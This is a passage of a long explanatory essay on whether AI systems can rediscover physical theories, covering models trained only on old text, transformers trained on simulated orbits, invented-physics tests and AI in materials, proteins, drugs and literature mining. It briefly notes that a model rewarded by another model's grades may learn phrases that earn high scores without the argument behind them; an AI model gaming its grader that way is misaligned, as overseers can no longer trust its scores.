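A more detailed proposal from May 2026, also called the Einstein Test, lets the system request experiments. A committee picks a historical breakthrough without telling the developers, and supplies everything known beforehand. The committee also describes the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, without highlighting the clues that later proved decisive. If the system requests an experiment that was possible in that period, experts provide the result. The system passes if it produces a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The number of experiments it requests would roughly measure how far its reasoning had replaced observation.

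### Models that have read only old text

For the project Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained the model further on physics texts and sample conversations, then gave it evidence that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. Examples include radioactive decay, the spectrum of light from hot objects, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla rewarded the model for good explanations of why the old physics failed.

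The problems give the model more help than Planck or Einstein had, because they pick out the important observations and present them as a challenge to accepted theory. Another language model with knowledge of modern physics graded the answers, and thousands of its grades can steer the first model towards ideas that were not in the books it was trained on. The first model may also learn which phrases earn high grades without learning the argument behind them.

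This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later version scored higher. The model card does not explain the scale. Hla kept the model from the point in training where its score peaked, which tends to inflate the score.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was already famous by 1930. Its developers would like to see whether it can arrive at later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation or the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

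An early experiment tested whether models of this kind could learn to program, although their training text predates digital computers. Each model saw a few short Python programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, Talkie saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, but forming a new theory would take much more.

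Keeping later knowledge out of these models is difficult. Old books can be misdated or include a modern introduction, and modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Talkie's developers filtered the text for anachronisms, but the finished model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also used Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after that process.

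According to another of Hla's model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the training data for the standard 22-billion-token GPT-1900 model also includes some text from after 1900, so Hla trained a separate model without that text.

Even a small leak of the answer into a model's training text could matter in a test of rediscovery. A 20-token sentence explaining that gravity is the curvature of spacetime would make up less than a ten-billionth of Talkie's training text. A model might not learn much from one such sentence, but if it later proposed curved spacetime, nobody could be sure that it had worked out the idea itself.

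The small size of these models is just as serious a problem. Talkie was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the usual rule of thumb, while GPT-1900 was trained on fewer than seven. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, but the amount of text written before 1911 is fixed. Much of the surviving text is also badly transcribed. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software gave only 30 percent of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70 percent.

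They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. An earlier cutoff would provide less text, and using only English would leave out a lot of what Einstein used, since much of the relevant physics and geometry first appeared in German, French or Italian.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

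Simulation avoids both leaks and shortages, because researchers can generate as much data as they like from a law they already know. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems that obey Newton's law of gravity and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The 109-million-parameter model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

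To find out whether it had learned about gravity along the way, the researchers trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. They then searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. In one sample of solar systems, the network's answers fitted F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). In another they fitted F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). All five samples gave different formulas, and none made physical sense.

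Missing data does not seem to explain this. Light and heavy planets follow practically the same orbits, so their positions don't reveal their masses, but the researchers had supplied two true forces from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. When they gave a much simpler method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers in all five samples.

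Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the underlying law. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives the extreme example of a description that replaces every state of a system with zero. This description predicts its own future perfectly, because that future is always zero, and it passed a common test for simplified physical models on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

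The network had trouble with the orbits partly because it divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them like unrelated words, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together in space. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the positions during training so that the network would learn to cope with its own small errors.

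With these changes, a network that could see 100 earlier positions represented the size and shape of each planet's ellipse, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. When the researchers let it see only the latest two positions, it represented the gravitational force instead, with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

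next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a × (Δt)²,

where the acceleration a depends on the planet's distance and direction from the sun. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can continue the curve without ever working out a. That version in fact predicted more accurately, because noise affected it less.

The researchers chose two positions because they knew that Newton's laws have this form, which gave the network a large hint. They also gave every sun the same mass. In the earlier study the suns' masses varied tenfold, and the pull of an unfamiliar sun cannot be worked out from two positions. The network did not write down an equation, and the researchers found the force inside it because they knew what to look for.

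Still, both networks learned from the same kind of orbits, and the input available to each network determined whether it learned something like Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force law. This is another case of underdetermination. The ellipse and the force law predict the same path for a lone planet, so only the prior can favor one over the other. Planets heavy enough to disturb each other would provide better evidence, because their paths are not exact ellipses.

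Vafa and colleagues also gave a small test to three general-purpose models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly covered Newton's law of gravitation. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet, with values for ten of them, and had to predict the values for the rest. The prompt didn't mention that the values were forces. Multiplying each value by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives nearly the same number every time, but the models usually failed to recognise that Newton's law applied, and most of their predictions were poor.

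### Invented worlds

Changing the laws of physics also keeps a model from remembering the answer. Zhang (2026) did this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, which tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was given 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of a world and had to work out its rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and check its own work, all without using modern physics terms such as "energy" or "inertia". Each model tried each world five times.

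In the easiest world, a push determines an object's speed rather than its acceleration, so F = mv replaces F = ma and a block stops as soon as the push ends. Nine of the 15 attempts got the physics right, but only six passed. The other three, all by GPT-5.5, failed because the list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Gemini reverted to F = ma in four of its five attempts. This world is more familiar than it looks, since textbooks often sum up Aristotle's view of motion with much the same formula.

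Six attempts also passed in a world that follows Aristotle's physics as a whole. The failed attempts often brought back modern ideas, such as density. Some of these failed as much for their wording as for their physics, because the rules forbade mentioning a banned idea, even to reject it.

No attempt passed in the hardest world, where every directly measured quantity shrinks by 1 percent a second. Of 60 numerical predictions, none got the direction of a change wrong, but 23 got its size wrong. The models often assumed that energy decayed at this rate and calculated everything else from that. A moving object's energy depends on the square of its speed, so if the energy falls by 1 percent a second, the speed falls by only about half a percent. These errors may be partly excusable, because the rule cannot hold for every quantity at once. For example, if the sides of a square shrink by 1 percent,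 its area shrinks by about 2 percent.

The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. Across the three worlds, 30 attempts contained a physics error, and in 22 of those the model reviewed its work and reported no errors. This would seriously handicap a theorist. Einstein reached his final equations in 1915 only after finding faults in a theory he had defended for two years.

Each model made five attempts in each world, and Zhang does not claim to rank the models, all three of which have since had successors. But GPT-5.5 worked out the right rules of the first world from the descriptions all five times, which is hard to explain as pure recall.

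### Disguised discoveries

The strongest evidence for recall comes from a small experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, published in October 2026. The researchers gave a small open-weight model (20 billion parameters) five pairs of rival explanations and asked which one in each pair was the true reinterpretation of the old theory. Three pairs came from history, including one that set Einstein's special relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The researchers made up the other two pairs.

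The model chose correctly in 87 percent of 60 trials when the names were visible. With meaningless labels instead, it got 48 percent right, or 53 percent if the researchers also withheld figures on how well each explanation fitted the data. Guessing would give 50 percent. The model was right about relativity every time, even with the names replaced, apparently because it recognised the algebra of Einstein's formula.

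On the made-up pairs, which had no history to remember, the model was right in 20 of 24 trials with the original names and only six of 24 with the labels. This makes it less clear that the model was remembering the history of the real theories and could not judge them. Meaningful names may make an argument easier to follow, as they do for people. A larger model might also cope better with the disguise. The result is a good reason to distrust tests that use famous discoveries, but it doesn't show that language models in general only recall.

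### What the models lack

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, think AI lacks the skill of asking the right question or inventing the right principle. They point out that AI's best-known successes in physics and related sciences, such as weather forecasting, predict well without offering a theory, while new theories often begin where data are sparse or misunderstood. This may be right, but none of these experiments tests it, because in every one the researchers chose the problem and selected the observations. Even in the Einstein Test, the researchers start by telling the system what puzzled scientists at the time.

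Missing evidence about the law in question explains little of the failure so far. The orbits contained enough information to recover Newton's law once the network had suitable assumptions, and the models in the invented worlds could usually tell which way things would change. Language models learn to reason from text as well as learning what was observed, and the surviving text from before 1911 may contain the observations Einstein needed but too little reasoning for a model to learn from. Modern models are trained on plenty of reasoning, but their training text also includes his answer, so testing them on his theory can't show whether they could have discovered it.

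Mathematics might solve this problem, because a model can practise it without learning anything new about nature. The geometry Einstein needed was in print by 1901, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could learn it well without seeing any later physics, provided its trainers did not choose the exercises with relativity in mind.

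## How far simulation and prediction have replaced physical experiment

Vafa and colleagues could simulate planetary orbits because they already knew Newton's law of gravity. Engineers have used simulations to help design aircraft and cars for decades, and AI models now make predictions about proteins, crystals and drugs. Such programs reduce the need for experiments in three ways, and each can fail for its own reasons. A diving board can serve as an example of all three.

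An engineer can calculate from known laws how far the board will bend. When a diver of weight F stands at the tip of a board of length L, the tip drops by

F × L³ / (3 × E × I),

where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the board's cross-section. The answer is reliable if the law holds for that material, if the engineer can solve the equation and if the measurements are good. Because the formula cubes the length, a 2 percent error in L causes a 6 percent error in the bend. A hidden crack that nobody measured would make the answer useless.

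Without the formula, the engineer could hang weights of 20 to 100 kg on similar boards and fit a line to the results. The line would give a good answer for 70 kg. At 500 kg the board would snap, but the engineer could not tell this from the line. A fitted model is reliable only close to the range in which someone has checked it.

The third use is screening, in which engineers use a prediction only to choose which experiments to run. The model can be crude because a real test follows. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible boards are good, and that a rough model accepts 80 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad. The engineer then builds 575 boards instead of 10,000, and about one in seven works. This avoids 94 percent of the tests but misses 20 good boards.

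### Aircraft, cars and warheads

The Navier–Stokes equations for airflow date from the nineteenth century, but nobody can solve them in full for an airliner. The calculation would have to follow every eddy, and the number of points it needs grows roughly as Re^(9/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, is a measure of the air's momentum relative to its viscosity. For a large wing, Re is about 50 million, so the calculation would need some 2 × 10¹⁷ points. Engineers instead replace the small eddies with a simpler formula and tune its constants to experiments, so the simulation is partly fitted to data rather than calculated entirely from known laws. This method works well in cruise, when the air follows the surface of the wing, and less well near a stall, when the air separates from it.

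Simulation still greatly reduces physical testing. Boeing tested about 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which entered service in 1982, and 7 to 11 for the 787 (company accounts vary). But the 787 also went through about 15,000 hours of wind-tunnel testing and then thousands of hours of test flights. In 2009, a ground test damaged the joint between the wing and body at a load that Boeing's computer model had predicted it would withstand, which delayed the first flight by about six months.

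Carmakers simulate crashes with programs descended from one that John Hallquist wrote in the 1970s at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. These programs divide a structure into small pieces and calculate the forces on each piece about every millionth of a second. A carmaker can run thousands of virtual crashes before building a prototype. The difficult inputs are how welds tear and how human bodies, which differ a lot, respond to impact. Crumpling metal can also magnify small differences, so two nearly identical cars may fold differently. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of cars sold in Europe, still crashes real cars. It accepts simulations of some side collisions, but only if the manufacturer shows that they match physical tests.

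The United States halted nuclear explosions in September 1992, after 1,054 tests, and its laboratories have since used simulations to help confirm that its warheads work. They still depend on physical data, because they fitted those simulations to measurements from the old explosions. They also take some warheads apart each year and run experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. To learn how plutonium ages, they mixed in an isotope that decays faster, so that the metal suffered decades of damage in a few years, and then measured the result.

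The same laboratories had less success simulating conditions they had not tested. Simulations suggested that the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, would soon produce more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the target. A campaign to achieve this failed in 2012, and the early shots released several times less energy than the simulations had predicted. The facility reached the goal in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments and design changes.

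### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Physicists know the laws that govern the folding, but simulating every atom until a typical protein finishes folding takes far too much computation. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 avoided that simulation by predicting shapes with a model fitted to about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined since the 1970s. At the usual estimate of $100,000 per structure, those structures represent about $17 billion of experimental work.

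AlphaFold also uses evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit it, so comparing related proteins from thousands of species shows which parts of the chain lie close together. In a blind test in 2020, about two thirds of AlphaFold's predictions were comparable in quality to laboratory structures, and DeepMind later released predictions for over 200 million proteins. This may be the best example of a program extracting answers from data people already had, because it required no new experiments beyond the earlier ones that made it possible.

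In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with raw X-ray data. Even in the predictions with the highest confidence scores, errors were about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and around 10 percent of these predictions had substantial mistakes. AlphaFold also tends to predict only one shape for proteins that switch between several, and often misses the effect of a single mutation.

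Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how small molecules such as drugs attach to proteins. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues altered a protein on the computer so that its pocket could no longer hold the molecule that normally sits there. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often put the molecule there anyway. They had evidently learned where such molecules usually sit, which is good enough for familiar proteins but unreliable for unusual ones.

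Experimental work on protein structures has not shrunk. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive that AlphaFold was trained on, released about 14,000 new structures in 2020 and more than 15,000 in 2024. Experimenters now often use an AlphaFold prediction as a starting point for interpreting their measurements. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new structures, though early adopters may already have been more productive.

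### Why one equation is not enough for materials

The properties of a crystal follow from the Schrödinger equation, which governs electrons and fits on one line. The trouble is that electrons influence one another, so a solution has to cover every combination of positions they could occupy. If we divide space into K points in each direction, a description of N electrons contains

K^(3N)

numbers. The smallest repeating unit of table salt has 28 electrons. With only ten points in each direction, the description would contain 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

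Physicists usually work with *density functional theory* instead, which needs only the density of electrons at each point, or 1,000 numbers on the same coarse grid. But they have to approximate the term for how the electrons affect each other, because nobody knows its exact form.

The band gap shows what this costs. It is the energy that an electron needs before it can move freely through a crystal, and it determines the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb. A simple approximation called LDA often gives less than half the true value. A method called GW is far better, but its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, compared with the third power for LDA. Suppose that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes:

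| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In 2006, Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues tested an elaborate version of GW, a method for calculating the electronic structure of materials. Even with this version, the calculated band gaps were off by about 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. Methods in common use still can't guarantee an error below 1 percent for an arbitrary crystal.

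This limit is computational, so a better mind might reduce it. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a neural network called Skala to supply the uncertain term in density functional theory. The training data were a large set of slow, highly accurate calculations on small molecules, and the researchers reported that Skala matched the accuracy of those calculations for certain energies of small molecules, with much less computation. In this case computation replaced measurement. But even an exact solution for pure silicon would not give the band gap of a particular block whose impurities and temperature nobody had measured.

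Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that some systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn what their rules lead to is to follow them step by step. Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. It predicted the simple parts of the patterns correctly but the complicated parts only roughly. The experiment used a small network and one rule, so it can't show that a better predictor is impossible. If Wolfram is right about crystals, though, growing one may be the quickest way to find out how it behaves, because its atoms all act at the same time.

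### The dispute over predicted crystals

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a program called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that should be stable. GNoME was trained on density functional theory calculations, which are themselves approximate. By then, laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals.

In 2024, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the stable crystals. They reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known substances, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. A more basic problem is that many real crystals are disordered, with two kinds of atom sharing the same positions at random, whereas the calculations give every atom a fixed place. One known, disordered substance can therefore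 appear in the list as several new, ordered ones. Critics found the same fault in the claims from the A-Lab, the robotic laboratory in Berkeley.

"Stable" here also means only that a crystal's calculated energy at absolute zero is lower than that of competing materials. The calculation doesn't show how to make the crystal. The results are much better understood as a list of candidates to test than as a set of discoveries, so the relevant figure is the proportion of useful materials among those that someone chooses to make. DeepMind's 736 examples don't provide that figure because they leave out failed attempts.

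Microsoft's MatterGen, which designs crystals to order, had a similar reception. In 2025 its developers asked it for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory made one of the materials it proposed and measured 169. An error of 15 percent is good for a first attempt, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that the compound appeared to be a disordered one that chemists had reported in 1972, and that MatterGen's training data included it.

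### Drugs

Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI first picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and then generated a molecule to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from looking for a target to having a molecule ready for formal safety studies. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, the company's projects reach that point an average of 13 months after they start, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry.

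After that, the drug went through the usual tests in animals and then in 78 healthy volunteers. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the next trial, in which 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 ml more at the end than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 ml less.

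These results are encouraging but weak evidence that the drug works. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the two groups are 11 to 186 ml and −116 to 76 ml. A rough calculation from these gives the drug an advantage of 119 ml, with an interval from slightly below zero to about 245 ml. Further analysis of the same 71 patients could not settle whether the drug works. That would take data from more patients, just as the casino inspector needed thousands of flips.

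Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before approval. This was five and a half years after the company announced the molecule in February 2021. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy reports that the trial will follow 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines. Alex Zhavoronkov, the head of Insilico, says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that "you're moving with the speed of traffic" once a candidate exists, acknowledging that AI doesn't shorten this part of development.

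Other AI-designed drugs show a similar pattern. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 such drugs had passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is a higher rate than usual. In Phase 2, which begins to test whether a drug works, four of ten had passed, which is about the normal rate. With so few drugs, this pattern could be chance. It could also arise if the models are good at predicting whether a molecule is safe and absorbable, because they have many past examples to learn from, but no better than people at identifying which proteins cause a disease.

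### Replacing animals

Simulation has made more progress in replacing animal tests. Congress dropped the legal requirement for them in 2022. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" in drug safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibodies. In December it proposed letting makers of many antibodies shorten or skip long toxicity studies in monkeys. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of US medical research, also began to favour alternatives to animal studies in 2025.

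Animal tests are a poor guide to how drugs work in people, so a substitute has a low standard to meet. According to the FDA's plan, over 90 percent of drugs that seem safe and effective in animals fail to win approval for people. Many of the substitutes are themselves experiments on human cells grown in the laboratory, and none of the plans eliminates human trials.

Simulation has completely replaced animal trials in at least one narrow field. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin pumps. Developers could test their software on 300 virtual patients and then go straight to human trials. The model mainly describes how food and insulin raise and lower blood sugar, so it would be useless for a drug that acted on something else. Its makers had fitted it to detailed measurements of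 about 200 people.

### Models of how a cell responds

A model that could predict how any cell responds to any change would replace many experiments. Several groups have trained large neural networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, hoping to predict the effect of switching a gene on or off.

In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such models with simple methods. In one test, experimenters had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs. The simple method added the two single effects. If gene A raised a third gene's activity by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and gene B lowered it by 0.5, the method predicted a rise of 1.5 for the pair. All seven models were less accurate than this sum.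 For genes that no one had switched on or off in the training data, none of the models consistently beat a linear formula or the average of all the effects in that data.

Henry Miller and colleagues objected later that year that common ways of scoring the predictions were flawed. Most changes to a cell alter only a few genes much, so a model that always predicts the average scores well without predicting the effects of any particular change. When they adjusted the scores to separate informative predictions from uninformative ones, some neural networks did beat the average. The criticism is fair, but beating the average is a weak test, and it doesn't refute the result on pairs. Nobody could yet use these models in place of the experiments whose results they predict.

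AlphaFold was trained on many thousands of protein shapes that laboratories had recorded, and a protein usually has one main shape. A cell's response, by contrast, depends on the cell's type, history and surroundings, and existing measurements cover few of the combinations.

### More ideas than anyone can test

If prediction speeds up and experiments don't, untested ideas should pile up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found signs of this. It surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The researchers surveyed said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent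 said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 46 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. To check a protein's predicted function, for example, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that clinical tests and replication are core to the scientific method, so he does not expect the time spent checking to vanish as models improve.

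The seven hours saved may be too high an estimate. Most of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells the models, and the scientists estimated the time themselves. The survey also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. The backlog is more believable because it is less flattering to Google, but the study did not examine whether the waiting hypotheses are any good, and a long list of poor ones would mean little. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) of OpenAI, which has an equal interest in the subject, found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing made up over half of the scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT.

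Google DeepMind calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. Models could help screen these ideas if they could predict which ones deserve a test. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports how 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, including how likely each idea was to be true. AI models' ratings of the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings, although a small model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. But that model learned to predict expert opinion, and nobody in the study ran the experiments to see which ideas were right.

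### Whether biology lacks data or instruments

Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, argues that more laboratories and faster robots would shorten the queue but would not be enough, because nobody can run the most important experiments on cells at any price. Plesa, who builds models of how human cells age, says that no instrument can be fast, measure many things and leave the cell alive all at once. Reading which genes are active gives about 20,000 measurements but kills the cell. Glowing labels let a biologist watch a living cell continuously, but they can track only three or four proteins before the colours blur together.

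Suppose, for example, a biologist examines 1,000 cells every hour, killing them each time, and always finds a certain gene active in half. Half of the cells might keep the gene on permanently, or every cell might switch it on or off each hour, with half on while the other half are off. As with the vitamin survey, both explanations predict the same counts, so the biologist could tell them apart by watching one living cell for two hours, but not by killing more cells.

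Plesa's model of success is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 explanation of the nerve impulse. They used a voltage clamp, which measures the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and continuously feeds in just enough current to hold that voltage at a chosen level. The current needed shows how readily charge flows through the membrane. They used these measurements to derive equations that still predict nerve impulses. The clamp combined observation with intervention, and did both faster than the membrane could change.

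The essay's title overstates the case, because a new instrument is valuable for the data it produces. Some useful interventions also don't require seeing the whole state of a cell. An automatic insulin pump, for example, controls a patient's blood sugar by tracking one quantity. But Plesa's argument explains something the Google study leaves open. Some hypotheses in the backlog can't be tested until a laboratory is free, and others may need an instrument that nobody has built.

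## Undiscovered knowledge in existing papers and data

Some questions can be answered without new laboratory work or instruments, by combining published results that nobody has read together. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this *undiscovered public knowledge*. One group of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has connected A to C because the specialists in each field don't read the other's work.

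### Fish oil and cold fingers

Swanson's first case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes small blood vessels close up, turning the fingers white and numb. Papers on Raynaud's reported that many patients had unusually thick blood, platelets (the cell fragments that form clots) that clumped too readily, and blood vessels that narrowed too easily. Separate papers on fish oil reported that it thinned the blood, made platelets clump less and relaxed blood vessels. Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

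Every step in this argument came from somebody's measurements, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Suppose that fish oil intake has a correlation of r₁ with thin blood, and that thin blood has a correlation of r₂ with freedom from attacks. The correlation between fish oil and freedom from attacks can then be anything in the range

r₁ × r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If both known correlations are 0.5, the unknown one can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 1, so fish oil could be associated with either fewer attacks or more. The papers gave Swanson a good reason to run a trial, but they did not show what the result would be.

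Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College ran a trial of fish oil for Raynaud's. They gave 32 patients 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long their fingers took to react to cold. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31 to 47 minutes in six weeks. Among patients with no underlying disease, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in five of 11 on fish oil and one of nine on olive oil. If the oil made no difference, a result at least this favorable to fish oil would still occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

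Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for the method. However, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) covered three trials of fatty acids for Raynaud's and found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement it examined, though many of the trials were poor. The idea was new and worth testing, but nobody has shown that it is right.

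### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988, Swanson described eleven indirect links between migraine and a lack of magnesium. One is that low magnesium seems to make the brain more prone to spreading depression, a slow wave of disturbed activity that many researchers think causes the visual symptoms of migraine.

In this case a few doctors had already made the direct connection. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1973 report by H. Vosgerau that magnesium injections had quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. The report received only two citations in the next 15 years. After Swanson discussed it along with two neglected papers from 1985, the three collected about 57 citations in ten years, and all but two of the citing papers also cited Swanson. Swanson guesses that readers had ignored Vosgerau because nobody knew how magnesium could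 affect migraine. If so, the eleven links mattered mainly because they gave people a reason to take an old observation seriously.

Reading produced the hypothesis in 1988, but almost four decades of trials have not settled how well magnesium prevents migraine. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), 81 patients took magnesium or a placebo for 12 weeks. Attacks fell by 41.6 percent with magnesium and 15.8 percent with the placebo. Patients had started with 3.6 attacks a month, so magnesium prevented roughly one more attack a month than the placebo. However, *Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis* found that only one of the two most rigorous trials showed a significant reduction in attacks, and rated the treatment "possibly effective". In *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate that magnesium prevents 0.8 attacks a month, with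 a 95 percent interval from 2.0 fewer attacks to 0.1 more, although it did make attacks less severe. In November 2025 the Cochrane organisation, which reviews medical evidence, published a plan to assess the question again.

### Why most connections are worthless

A computer can easily find every chain from A to B to C in the medical literature, but it finds far too many. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) reports that "blood" appeared in 17.5 percent of nearly 13 million records. Even an obscure term is usually linked to some very common term, and through it to most others. The links can also be absurd. *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* (Preiss and Stevenson, 2017) describes a test using software that extracts statements such as "X treats Y". In one version of the test, the only terms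 connecting fish oil to Raynaud's were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth".

Wren tried to rank the chains by how informative their links are. The score for a link is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)),

where P is the share of records that mention a term. Two terms that each appear in a tenth of all records should appear together in a hundredth by chance, which gives a score of 1. If they appear together in 3 percent, the score is 3. Wren treated a chain as no stronger than its weaker link. On this measure magnesium came 458th in the list for migraine, and fish oil came 1,512th in the list for Raynaud's. Simply counting shared links did slightly better, placing them 166th and 1,025th.

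Developers have often tested such programs by checking whether they can repeat Swanson's discoveries. *Literature-based discovery* criticises this practice because it relies on a small set of cases that similar methods had already found. A more demanding test, the historical backtest, gives a system only the papers published up to some date and scores its suggestions against later publications.

Preiss and Stevenson ran a system that looks for undiscovered links on papers published up to the end of 2005. It generated 1.05 billion pairs of terms that had a link in common but no direct link. About 526,000 of these pairs, or one in 2,000, acquired a direct link in papers from 2006 to 2015. The best filter, which discarded pairs in which both terms had a great many links, reduced the list to 131 million and raised the success rate to about one in 600, but lost more than half of the successes.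 These rates are somewhat too low, since some true links may have gone unnoticed until after 2015 and others are too obvious to publish. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, a laboratory could not test every pair on the list.

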